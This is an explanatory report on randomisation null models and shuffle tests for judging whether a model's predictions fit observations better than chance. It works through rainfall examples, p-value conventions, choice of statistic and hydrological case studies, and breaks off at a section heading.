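# Randomisation null models for testing whether a model fits observations better than chance

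## What the test asks

A randomisation null model tests how much of the agreement between a model's predictions and the observations could be due to chance. The analyst breaks the link between the two by shuffling the predictions or replacing them with random numbers, then measures the agreement again. The analyst repeats this many times to find the scores that chance tends to produce, and compares the model's own score with them. "Model" here means anything that makes predictions, such as a computer simulation, a regression equation or a person.

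Chance alone can make a model agree with many observations. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, rain fell on 105, and 304 of the 365 forecasts were right, which is 83%. Someone who assigned the same 120 rain forecasts to days at random would still be right on about 209 days, or 57%, mostly by correctly predicting dry days. The baseline for judging the forecaster's 83% is therefore 57% rather than zero.

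### Ten predictions of April rain

Suppose a forecaster predicts the April rainfall at one weather station, in centimetres, ten years running.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Observed | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

High predictions tend to go with wet Aprils, and the correlation is 0.53. A colleague asks whether someone who knew nothing about the weather might have done as well.

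An *observation* is a recorded outcome, such as the 4 cm in the gauge in year 1. The gauge has errors of its own, which most analysts ignore when they are small compared with the forecast errors. A *prediction* is the value the model gave for that outcome, here 6 cm. The *pairing* is the rule that matches each prediction with one observation, which in the table is the one from the same year. The test depends on the pairing because it has to distinguish a forecaster who knows which amount belongs to which year from one who matched them by luck.

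### Mean squared error, correlation and the coefficient of efficiency

A *fit statistic* is a number that measures how closely predictions match observations. Three of them recur below, where Pᵢ and Oᵢ are the prediction and observation for case i, Ō is the average observation and n is the number of cases.

The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average of the squared differences:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)²

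In year 1 the forecaster was 2 cm too high, which gives a squared error of 4. The squared errors over the ten years add up to 22, so the MSE is 2.2, where a smaller value means a better forecast.

*Correlation* measures how consistently predictions and observations rise and fall together. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1, where larger is better.

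The *coefficient of efficiency* compares the MSE with the variance of the observations:

E = 1 − MSE / variance of the observations

The variance here is the average squared distance of the observations from their mean, with n rather than n − 1 in the denominator. For the ten Aprils it is 3.0, so E = 1 − 2.2/3.0, or about 0.27. Perfect predictions give 1. A *constant forecast* of 6 cm every year, the average of the observations, has an MSE equal to the variance and so gives exactly 0. A negative value means that the constant forecast has a lower MSE than the model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, since nobody knows the average of the next ten Aprils in advance, but it provides a convenient zero point.

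The three statistics can give sharply conflicting results. Adding 3 cm to each of the forecaster's predictions leaves the correlation at 0.53, because the highs and lows still fall in the same years. But it raises the MSE from 2.2 to 11.2 and lowers the coefficient of efficiency to about −2.7. In the meteorologist Allan Murphy's terms, which *Forecast verification* sets out, correlation measures association, MSE measures accuracy, and the coefficient of efficiency measures skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast.

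Squaring matters too. Bardsley and Purdie (2007), in *An invalidation test for predictive models*, write the coefficient for hydrologists in a more general form:

E_c = 1 − Σ|Oᵢ − Pᵢ|ᶜ / Σ|Oᵢ − Ō|ᶜ

With c = 2 this is the version above. With c = 1 it uses absolute errors, which give less weight to the extreme years. The forecaster's absolute errors sum to 14, and so do the distances of the observations from their mean, so E₁ is exactly 0. The forecaster therefore only ties with the constant forecast when c = 1, although it wins when c = 2. Both measures are reasonable, so the analyst should choose the fit statistic before seeing the results, based on the kind of error that matters in practice.

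### From one score to a p-value

The analyst can't answer the colleague from these numbers alone, because a correlation of 0.53 might be rare or quite ordinary for a guesser. To find out which, the analyst needs to see what correlations a guesser gets.

A *null model* is a way of making predictions that have no link to the observations they are paired with. One way is to shuffle the ten predictions and assign them to the ten years in their new order. A shuffle might happen to reverse them, so that year 1 gets the 6 meant for year 10, year 2 gets the 4 meant for year 9, and so on. The correlation would then be 0.21, the MSE 3.4 and the coefficient of efficiency −0.13. The *reference distribution* is the spread of values the fit statistic takes over many shuffles, and the test compares the forecaster's 0.53 with that distribution.

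The *p-value* is the proportion of scores in the reference distribution that are at least as good as the model's own. The lecture slides *Permutation and Randomization Tests* retell a simple example that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A woman claimed she could taste whether the tea or the milk had gone into the cup first. Fisher's design had eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. Her verdicts serve as the predictions, which are compared with the cups as observations. If she knows that there are four of each kind, she can choose the four "tea first" cups in 70 different ways, only one of which is entirely right. Someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score, so the p-value of a perfect score is 1/70, or about 0.014.

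That calculation treats all 70 answers as equally likely for a guesser. The random order of the cups guarantees this in the tea experiment. Elsewhere the analyst has to rely on *exchangeability*, which means that the values have the same joint distribution in any order. Cards from a well-mixed pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. A year's monthly temperatures are not exchangeable, because a list that climbs and falls gradually is far more likely than one that jumps from January's value to July's and back to February's.

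The p-value's validity depends on exchangeability. Suppose the predictions have no link to the observations and at least one of the two lists is exchangeable. Then every way of pairing them was equally likely to occur, so the observed pairing is no more likely than any other to score in the top 5%. A forecaster with no skill therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the fit statistic or the shape of the rainfall distribution.

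### Two tests called "goodness of fit"

In statistics courses, "goodness of fit" usually means something close to the opposite of what it means here. A *null hypothesis* is an assumption that the analyst adopts provisionally and then looks for evidence against. In a classical goodness-of-fit test, the model itself is the null hypothesis. To test a die, for example, the analyst assumes it is fair, throws it many times, and checks whether the counts are too far from equal. A small p-value is evidence against the fair-die model, while a large one gives no reason to reject it.

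In a randomisation test of predictions, the null hypothesis is that predictions and observations are unrelated, so a small p-value is evidence for the model, or at least for some link between its predictions and the observations. Readers of a report that a model "passed a goodness-of-fit test, p = 0.40" need to know which kind of test it was, because 0.40 is a pass in the classical test but a failure in a randomisation test.

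Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, criticised the usual validation tests for assuming that the model is acceptable, which makes them more likely to validate it when they have low power. Power is the probability that a test detects a real fault, and it falls when there is less data. Suppose a model's predictions are 1 cm too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm. A standard t-test of "no difference between predicted and observed means" gives t = 1.0 after four years, far below the 3.18 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the model passes. After forty years, the same bias and scatter give t = 3.2 against a threshold of about 2.0, so the model fails even though it is no worse than before. Such a test gives modellers an incentive to collect less data.

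The ten Aprils show another weakness of that test. Predictions and observations both average 6 cm, so t is exactly zero and the forecaster passes with the best possible result. But the reversed list, with its predictions against the wrong years, passes equally well, because its average is also 6 cm and a comparison of means doesn't depend on which prediction is paired with which year.

Robinson and Froese's remedy was the equivalence test, which they tried on a forest growth model with extensive field measurements. Its null hypothesis is that the model is unacceptable, and the analyst rejects this only when the data show that predictions and observations differ by less than a tolerance fixed beforehand. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) extended the idea from averages to individual predictions. A randomisation test also presumes the model inadequate until the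 data show otherwise. Bardsley and Purdie counted this among the advantages of their version, whose null hypothesis is that the model has no predictive ability. Under such a null hypothesis, scarce data make it harder for a model to pass. With three distinct outcomes and three perfect predictions, for example, there are only six possible pairings, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6 and the modeller has to collect more data.

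A randomisation test demands much less of a model than an equivalence test does. It requires only that the predictions be related to the observations, whereas an equivalence test requires them to be close, by a standard that somebody has to defend. A large p-value from a handful of cases means that those cases are no evidence of the model's worth, but it does not prove the model worthless.

Pitman's *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* presents the argument as a trial. The suspects behind an apparent effect are various natural causes and the statistician, who may have produced it by attaching meaningless labels to things. The court presumes the statistician guilty and reconstructs the crime, varying only the labels and keeping everything else as it was. If chance labelling would seldom produce so striking a result, the statistician is acquitted and suspicion moves to the natural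 causes. In the test of the ten Aprils, the labels specify which prediction goes with which year.

### Shuffle, draw or refit

Ecologists have argued about null models since the 1970s, and Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recount in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* that the field defines them broadly enough to include both randomising the data and sampling from a known or imagined distribution. A *shuffle null*, the hat method, reorders the model's own predictions and so keeps their mean and variance. A *drawn null* replaces the predictions with new random numbers, for instance ten from a bell curve with mean 6 and variance 3, and the analyst has to choose that mean and variance. A *refit null* is for models that were tuned on the same observations used to judge them. A regression with nine adjustable slopes and an intercept can usually match ten April observations perfectly, even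 if its inputs are unrelated to them. Shuffling its finished predictions doesn't correct for this, because the chance agreement arose during fitting. The analyst instead breaks the link between inputs and observations, for example by reordering the rainfall figures, and repeats the whole fitting procedure each time.

In a t-test, the assumptions determine both the statistic and its reference distribution. In a randomisation test, as Gotelli and Ulrich point out for ecology, the analyst usually chooses the two separately, and the choice of null model strongly affects the result. A claim that a model fits better than chance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the null model.

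### Where the tests came from

The reasoning came from field experiments in the 1930s. Fisher's other well-known example used Charles Darwin's measurements of maize. Darwin had fifteen pairs of plants, each with one plant from a cross-fertilised parent and one from a self-fertilised parent. If parentage made no difference to height, swapping the two labels within a pair would only reverse the sign of that pair's difference. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to assign the labels, and the test compares the actual sum of the differences with the sums under all of them. E. J. G. Pitman generalised the approach in papers published in 1937 and 1938. One of them dealt with the correlation coefficient, and the ten-April problem derives directly from it.

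*On the term "randomization test"* (Hemerik, 2023) traces the name to a 1937 article by E. S. Pearson, who also used the term "randomization distribution" for what this report calls the reference distribution. Pearson's tests went through every allowed rearrangement. Eden and Yates had already used random shuffling in 1933, but the method stayed laborious for decades. *Permutation Methods* (Ernst, 2004) notes that it has become more practical as computing power has grown. The term "permutation test" appeared in 1952, and the following year Box and Andersen argued that it was the better name because the method does not need a randomised experiment. The method needs only exchangeability, meaning that rearranging the observations leaves their likelihood unchanged.

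Some statisticians still reserve the term "randomisation test" for experiments with random assignment, and the distinction has practical consequences for testing forecasts. Vanhove (2025), in *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference*, distinguishes randomness that comes from sampling a population from randomness that researchers create by assigning people to groups by lot. In the second case, the researchers know the probabilities because they set them. Rainfall isn't assigned to years by lot, so anyone who shuffles the ten predictions has to argue that the years are exchangeable. That assumption is probably not far wrong for April totals a year apart, but it would be a bad one for ten consecutive days of rain.

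## Running a shuffle test, step by step

A shuffle test needs a list of observations, a list of predictions in the same order and a few lines of code. The model must have produced its predictions without seeing those observations, since a model tuned on them needs a refit null instead. The steps are:

1. Choose the fit statistic, the significance threshold and the number of shuffles, k, before looking at any results.
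2. Compute the fit statistic for the predictions in their actual order.
3. Put the predictions in a random order, with every order equally likely, and leave the observations where they are.
4. Compute the same statistic for the new pairing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are k shuffled scores.
6. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the model's own, and call this number b. For an error measure such as MSE, "at least as good" means equal or lower. For correlation or the coefficient of efficiency, it means equal or higher.
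7. Report p = (b + 1)/(k + 1), along with the fit statistic, the number of pairs and k.

Shuffling the observations instead makes no difference, as Mason (2008) notes in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, because only the pairing matters.

The ten April forecasts have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and about 7% of them give a correlation of 0.53 or more, so the p-value is about 0.07. Someone who assigned the forecaster's ten amounts to years at random would do at least as well about one time in 14, so the colleague's doubt was reasonable.

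The textbook formula for the significance of a correlation, which uses Student's t distribution, gives a similar 0.06 here, but it can be much further off. Mason tested forecasts of January–March rainfall in Brisbane for 1971–2000, which had a correlation of about 0.35 with the observed totals. The formula gave a 2.8% chance of a correlation that high, while 10,000 shuffles gave about twice that. The formula assumes that both lists follow a bell curve, but Brisbane's rainfall is strongly skewed. Shuffling keeps the skewed values as they are and doesn't require that assumption.

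### Five predictions and 120 orderings

With five pairs it is possible to check every ordering.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Predicted | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 200, so the MSE is 40. Five predictions have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings. One of them, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, matches the observations perfectly and has an MSE of 0. Four others have an MSE of 40, each with one pair of neighbouring values the wrong way round:

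- 20, 10, 30, 40, 50
- 10, 30, 20, 40, 50
- 10, 20, 40, 30, 50 (the model's own)
- 10, 20, 30, 50, 40

All the rest are worse. Five orderings out of 120 do at least as well as the model, so p = 5/120, or 0.042.

The full reference distribution gives the p-value for any other score the model might have had:

| MSE | Orderings with this MSE | Orderings at least this good | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
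| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | 0.042 |
| 80 | 3 | 8 | 0.067 |
| 120 | 6 | 14 | 0.117 |
| 160 | 7 | 21 | 0.175 |
| 200 to 800 | 99 | 27 to 120 | 0.225 to 1 |

If the model had also swapped its first two predictions, its MSE would have been 80 and its p-value 0.067. With so few cases, one more swap between neighbours is enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

The coefficient of efficiency gives the same p-value as the MSE. Shuffling leaves the variance of the observations at 200, so the efficiency is always 1 − MSE/200 and the same five orderings score best. Bardsley and Purdie state the general rule that two fit statistics give the same test result whenever one always rises or always falls as the other increases.

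### Every ordering or a random sample

A full count gives an exact p-value but is feasible only for short lists. Eleven pairs have about 40 million orderings, which a computer could score in 40 seconds at a million a second. Twenty pairs have 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take the same computer about 77,000 years. Bardsley and Purdie suggest a full count for up to 11 pairs and random shuffles for longer lists.

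After a full count, the p-value is the number of orderings at least as good as the actual one divided by the total number of orderings, without the 1s added in step 7. *How do my distributions differ?*, a paper on a similar test, points out that the actual arrangement is already in the count. In the example above, it is one of the five.

With four pairs, the predictions can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. A model therefore passes at the 5% level only if no other ordering of its predictions fits the observations at least as well. If two of the four predictions are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so at least two orderings share the best score. The p-value then can't fall below 2/24, or 0.083, which makes the test pointless at the 5% level.

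Discarding shuffles because they leave some predictions in their original places makes the test invalid. In the five-pair example, 44 of the 120 orderings move every prediction, and none of them has an MSE of 40 or less. An analyst who used only those 44 would report a p-value of 1/45, or 0.022, about half the correct value. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the permitted rearrangements must form a mathematical group, which means they must include leaving everything in place, the reverse of each rearrangement, and the result of doing any two in succession. The full set of 120 orderings meets this condition, but the 44 do not because they leave out the original order.

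The permutation_test function in SciPy, a free Python library, has two default settings that are wrong for a shuffle test. By default it compares two independent groups, so the analyst has to select the "pairings" option. It also doubles the smaller of the two tail probabilities, so a model with an unusually bad fit could get a small p-value. To test only for an unusually good fit, the analyst has to select "less" for MSE or "greater" for correlation.

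The analyst should also give the function only one of the two lists to shuffle. If the function receives both, it shuffles both, and five pairs have 14,400 arrangements instead of 120. That exceeds the default limit of 9,999, so the function takes a random sample rather than quickly going through all 120.

### Counting ties

Step 6 counts ties against the model because a shuffled ordering with the same score fits the observations as well as the model does. Counting only strictly better orderings in the five-pair example would give 1/120, or 0.008, and make the evidence look five times as strong as it is.

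Counting ties this way is safe but slightly strict, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) note in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*. No ordering in the example has a p-value between 0.042 and 0.067, so a test at the 5% level passes an unskilled model only 4.2% of the time. Hemerik and Goeman describe a correction that counts a random fraction of the ties instead of all of them, which brings the rate to exactly 5%. The p-value in the example would then fall between 0.008 and 0.042, depending on a random number. Two analysts with the same data could report quite different results, so the correction doesn't seem worthwhile for a gain of 0.8 of a percentage point.

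Computer rounding can hide ties. SciPy's manual gives an example with four pairs and a correlation of 0.8. Four of the 24 orderings do at least as well, so the correct p-value is 0.167. But some of the tied correlations are stored as 0.7999999999999998, so a simple comparison counts them as worse and gives 0.146. SciPy's function therefore treats nearly equal values as ties. Analysts who write their own code can do the same, or choose a statistic that is always a whole number, as the sum of squared errors is when the data are whole numbers.

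### Why the p-value is never zero

When none of k random shuffles does as well as the model, the proportion b/k is zero. The true p-value can't be zero, because a random guess could have produced the model's own ordering. Step 7 therefore adds one to both b and k, giving (b + 1)/(k + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive the rule by supposing that the model has no skill. Its score is then one more draw from the same pool as the k shuffled scores, so if there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any rank among the k + 1. The chance that b or fewer of the shuffled scores beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(k + 1), which is the p-value. Hemerik and Goeman found this argument incomplete, because shuffles of one data set are not independent draws in the way that fresh simulations are. They used the group condition to prove the rule for shuffles.

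The simple proportion passes too many unskilled models. With 100 shuffles and a 5% threshold, b/k passes a model when b is 5 or less, which happens for an unskilled model with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. With 20 shuffles the figure is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 5.1%. The error is therefore harmless for a single test with many shuffles, but it becomes serious when an analyst runs thousands of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Anyone who tests forecasts separately at thousands of weather stations faces the same problem.

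The simple proportion is still common. *Measuring simulation-observation fit*, an article for people who build social simulations, includes a program that shuffles the observations 1,000 times and divides the count by 1,000, so it can print a p-value of zero. Its worked example compares six yearly counts of one person's friends with a simulation in which the number always rises. The program gives p = 0.043. Six observations have only 720 orderings, and checking them all gives 30/720, or 0.042.

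Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), a blog post that favours adding one, reports an objection from the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso. They argue that if the model has skill, its score comes from a different distribution from the shuffled scores and shouldn't be pooled with them. They are right about the distributions, but a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model has no skill, and pooling is correct under that assumption.

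Random shuffles can repeat an ordering, which makes (b + 1)/(k + 1) slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth give an exact formula that corrects for this. Their example compares two groups of five, with 252 possible arrangements and 100 shuffles. If no shuffle does as well as the original data, the exact p-value is 0.0080, while the simple rule gives 0.0099. The correction matters only when the shuffles cover a sizeable share of the possible orderings, and then it is usually feasible to test every ordering instead.

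Bardsley and Purdie handled the zero differently. They reported the simple proportion b/k, and where b was zero they gave an upper limit instead:

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If counting every possible shuffle would give the value p, then k random shuffles all do worse than the model with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest value reasonably compatible with none of the k shuffles doing as well as the model. This limit is about 3/k. For 100,000 shuffles it is 0.00003, while the +1 rule gives 0.00001.

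The limit is a 95% confidence bound on the p-value a full count would give, whereas (b + 1)/(k + 1) is itself a valid p-value. The limit is more cautious, but it covers only the case b = 0. If one shuffle in 100,000 matched the model, Bardsley and Purdie's method would give 0.00001, which looks like stronger evidence than the "less than 0.00003" for a model that no shuffle matched. Under the +1 rule, the p-value always rises with b, so it is the better default.

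### How many shuffles

A p-value from random shuffles has a sampling error of its own, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/k).

| Shuffles (k) | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error when p is near 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |

Advice on how many shuffles to run varies. Mason describes a few thousand as typical, and Bardsley and Purdie recommend 100,000 to fix p to two decimal places. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of computer-predicted protein structures, sets the minimum at α(1 − α)/ε² shuffles to keep the standard error below ε at the threshold α. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, this comes to 1,900.

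Many textbook examples use about 1,000 shuffles, which is too few when the p-value is close to the threshold. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, considered data for which counting every possible shuffle would give a p-value of 0.06. An analyst who uses 1,000 random shuffles has a 7.8% chance of reporting a value below 0.05, but with 9,999 the chance is well under one in 10,000. The error can also go in the other direction, as in the five-pair example, where the true p-value is 0.042 but about one run in ten with 999 shuffles would give more than 0.05.

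Stoepker and Castro also warn against rerunning the test on the same data. An analyst who ran their example ten times and kept the lowest p-value would have a better than even chance of getting below 0.05. It is safer to fix the random number generator's seed in advance and publish it, so that others can reproduce the exact result.

With 99 shuffles and a 5% threshold, a model passes if no more than four shuffles match it, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 0.05. With 118 shuffles the limit is still four, so the 19 extra shuffles only make the test harder to pass. At 119 the limit rises to five. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that a test's power rises and falls in this sawtooth pattern however large the number of shuffles, k, becomes. They recommend choosing k in advance so that (k + 1) times the threshold is a whole number, which is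 why the shuffle counts in the table end in nines. The effect is small for large k: by their formula, using 1,000 shuffles instead of 999 reduces power by at most 0.3 of a percentage point. For most purposes 9,999 is a sensible choice, because the computation usually takes seconds.

When each round is slow, for example because it refits a large model, the analyst may want to stop early. Fischer and Ramdas developed a method that lets the analyst stop whenever the result looks good, which is not valid in an ordinary shuffle test. They imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each shuffle, that the new score will be worse than the model's. The payouts are fair if the model has no skill. A gambler who stakes everything each time has $2 after one win, $3 after two and $20 after nineteen.

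In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 1 in 20, so the analyst can stop on reaching twenty dollars and report p = 0.05. A gambler who stakes everything on each shuffle would lose it all the first time a shuffle matched the model, so Fischer and Ramdas designed strategies that hold some money back. With these strategies, the analyst can stop at any time, for any reason, and still have a valid p-value.

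### Rivers, a lake and a well

Bardsley and Purdie tried the shuffle test on several hydrological models, using the coefficient of efficiency E_c as the fit statistic. The table gives the ordinary efficiency (squared errors, c = 2) and the p-values for four values of the exponent c.

| Data | Pairs | Efficiency (c = 2) | p, c = 0.5 | p, c = 1 | p, c = 2 | p, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Pukaki, spring inflows | 10 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
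| The same without 1976 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Lake Pukaki, winter inflows | 10 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Water level in a coastal well | not given | −1.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Tarawera River, flood peaks | 12 | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Yellow River, annual flow | 4 | −0.57 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first model predicted, one season ahead, the volume of water flowing into Lake Pukaki in New Zealand for the springs of 1972 to 1981. Its p-value was 0.06, just missing the 5% level. The forecast for 1976 was particularly bad, but removing it left the p-value at 0.06 because there were also fewer years to shuffle.

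Bardsley and Purdie then entered the ten years twice, to make twenty pairs. The efficiency stayed at 0.29, but the p-value fell to 0.01. They used this to illustrate how the test's power grows with the number of cases, while noting that the copies contain no new information. The shuffle treats all twenty values as separate evidence, even though ten are copies. The test can give misleading results in a similar way when successive values in real data are strongly linked.

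A different model, for winter inflows from 1963 to 1972, passed with an efficiency of 0.59 and a p-value of 0.02.

A regression model used pumping rates to predict the water level in the well, which is near Whangamata in New Zealand. The model's efficiency was −1.2, meaning it did much worse than always predicting the average level. But its p-value was 0.006, because nearly all shuffles of its predictions did even worse. Bardsley and Purdie took this as encouragement to improve the model, which followed the pattern of the observed levels but not their values.

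The Tarawera River model predicted daily flow over four years with an efficiency of 0.55, and none of 100,000 shuffles had a higher efficiency. A model of daily flow will nearly always pass this test, because flow changes little from one day to the next. A more demanding test used only the 12 flood peaks above 50 cubic metres per second. The model tended to predict these too low and had an efficiency of −0.39, but its p-value of 0.01 suggests that it partly distinguished the larger floods from the smaller ones.

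The last model, which combined a global climate model with a model of the river basin, predicted the mean annual flow of the upper Yellow River in China. The test used four pairs and gave a p-value of 0.12. Bardsley and Purdie concluded that the data were too few to confirm any predictive ability but might justify collecting more. Four pairs have 24 orderings, so every exact p-value is a multiple of 1/24. Of their figures for this river, 0.12 fits 3/24 (0.125) and 0.20 is near 5/24 (0.208), but 0.23 and 0.10 are not close to any multiple, so the figures can't all be right.

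For absolute and squared errors (c = 1 and c = 2), all six rows lead to the same verdict at the 5% level, which Bardsley and Purdie found encouraging. This agreement does not hold outside that range. As c rises from 0.5 to 3, the p-value for the flood peaks falls from 0.14 to 0.004, probably because higher exponents give more weight to the largest floods. For the well, it rises from 0.003 to 0.013. Bardsley and Purdie did not suggest using 0.5 or 3 in practice, but an analyst who tried all four exponents on the flood peaks and reported only the best could present a doubtful result as a very strong one. This is why the procedure starts with choosing the statistic.

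## What a shuffle keeps fixed, and what it therefore cannot see

A shuffle reorders the predictions but doesn't change their average or spread. Part of the mean squared error depends on which prediction goes with which observation. The rest depends only on the averages and spreads of the two lists, so it is the same in every shuffle and can't affect the p-value. This explains the odd result for the coastal well, where Bardsley and Purdie's test gave a p-value of 0.006 to a model with an efficiency of −1.2.

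### Splitting the mean squared error

Let P̄ and Ō be the average prediction and the average observation, s_p and s_o the two standard deviations (with n in the denominator), and r the correlation. Each error is the sum of three pieces:

Pᵢ − Oᵢ = (P̄ − Ō) + (Pᵢ − P̄) − (Oᵢ − Ō)

Squaring this and averaging over the cases gives three squares and three cross-products. Two of the cross-products vanish, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The remaining one is −2 times the covariance, which equals r·s_p·s_o. The result is:

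MSE = (P̄ − Ō)² + s_p² + s_o² − 2·r·s_p·s_o

The difference P̄ − Ō is the *bias*. In the ten Aprils the bias is 0, the variances are 1.2 and 3.0, and the covariance is 1.0, so the MSE is 0 + 1.2 + 3.0 − 2 × 1.0 = 2.2, as before.

Dividing by the variance of the observations and rearranging gives the coefficient of efficiency:

E = r² − (r − s_p/s_o)² − ((P̄ − Ō)/s_o)²

Efficiency can never exceed r². A model loses efficiency if its predictions vary too much or too little, and loses more if they are too high or too low on average. For the well, these losses must have outweighed the correlation.

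### What happens to each term

Shuffling changes only r in the formula. Over all possible orderings, r averages zero because each prediction is paired with each observation equally often. Its variance is exactly 1/(n − 1), whatever the data. The variance would be 1/n if every position received an independent draw from the list of predictions, but a shuffle uses each prediction only once, so a high value in one place makes high values elsewhere slightly less likely, which raises the variance. DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, state the same result for √n·r, whose variance over shuffles is n/(n − 1).

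The reference distribution of the MSE follows directly:

- its mean is (P̄ − Ō)² + s_p² + s_o²
- its standard deviation is 2·s_p·s_o/√(n − 1)
- the model's MSE lies r·√(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean

The bias and both spreads cancel out of the last line. For the ten Aprils, the shuffled MSEs have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.26. The forecaster's MSE of 2.2 is 1.58 standard deviations below that mean, which matches 0.53 × 3 up to rounding.

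With many cases and no extreme outliers, the shuffled correlations follow a bell curve closely, so an analyst can look up r·√(n − 1) in a normal table. The approximation is fair even for short lists. It gives a p-value of 0.057 for the ten Aprils, where counting every ordering gives about 0.07, and 0.036 for the five-pair example, where the exact value is 0.042. The correlation required to pass at the 5% level falls as the number of cases grows, from about 0.55 with 10 cases to 0.17 with 100 and only 0.016 with 10,000.

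If two statistics always improve or worsen together when the predictions are shuffled, they give the same p-value. The shuffle test is therefore a test of correlation for any statistic that improves whenever the MSE falls, including the root mean squared error, the ordinary coefficient of efficiency, the covariance and the correlation itself. The squared correlation, R², is an exception because it treats a strong negative correlation as a good fit, so a model that predicted everything backwards could pass. In the five-pair example, the five best orderings have five mirror images with negative correlations, so R² gives a p-value of 10/120, or 0.083, instead of 0.042.

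### Four sets of predictions with the same p-value

In the five-pair example, the observations ran from 10 to 50 in steps of 10. The table shows results for the original predictions, then for the same predictions after adding 30 to each, multiplying each by 10, or shrinking them towards 30 to a tenth of their original spread.

| Predictions | MSE | Mean MSE of shuffles | Standard deviation of shuffles | Efficiency | p-value |
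|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 30, 50 | 40 | 400 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.042 |
| 40, 50, 70, 60, 80 | 940 | 1,300 | 200 | −3.70 | 0.042 |
| 100, 200, 400, 300, 500 | 89,500 | 93,100 | 2,000 | −446.5 | 0.042 |
| 28, 29, 31, 30, 32 | 166 | 202 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.042 |

The correlation is 0.9 in every row, so the model's MSE is always 0.9 × √4 = 1.8 standard deviations below the shuffles' average. The predictions with 30 added have an MSE of 940, far above the 200 that a constant forecast of 30 would have. Predictions entered in millimetres instead of centimetres would also pass the test as easily as predictions in the right unit.

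This is reasonable if the question is whether the predictions are high where the observations are high and low where they are low. Subtracting 30 from the second set, for example, restores an efficiency of 0.80. But the result misleads a reader who takes "p = 0.042 for the MSE" to mean that the errors are small. To penalise bias, the test needs a null model whose average and spread don't come from the predictions.

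### Absolute errors

The mean absolute error doesn't split up in the same way, so a shuffle test that uses it isn't simply a test of correlation. The statisticians Paul Mielke and Kenneth Berry built a family of permutation tests on average distances of this kind. Their measure of agreement is

1 − δ/μ

where δ is the average distance between each prediction and its own observation, and μ is the average distance between every prediction and every observation. Because each prediction meets each observation equally often, μ is also the average of δ over all shuffles.

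Duveiller, Fasbender and Meroni (2016), in *Revisiting the concept of a symmetric index of agreement for continuous datasets*, point out that μ takes a lot of computation for large data sets, since a million pairs require a trillion comparisons. The variance formula avoids these comparisons for squared distances, but they found no equally simple formula for absolute distances. Sorting both lists first reduces the computation considerably.

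In the five-pair example, absolute errors give the original predictions the same p-value as squared errors, 0.042. But adding a constant to the predictions now changes the result:

| Added to every prediction | p-value, squared errors | p-value, absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.042 | 1 |

Bias makes the absolute-error test less able to detect that the order is right, so the last column is not a sensible penalty for bias. Once every prediction is at least as high as every observation, the absolute errors add up to the total of the predictions minus the total of the observations, in any order. All 120 orderings then tie and the p-value is 1, although the correlation is still 0.9. With a shift of only 10, even predictions in perfect order would get a p-value of 0.13.

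Something similar may have affected the Tarawera flood peaks, which the model underpredicted. The p-value was 0.03 with absolute errors and 0.01 with squared errors. Analysts who use absolute errors should therefore check for bias before interpreting a high p-value.

### Lin's coefficient and Cohen's kappa

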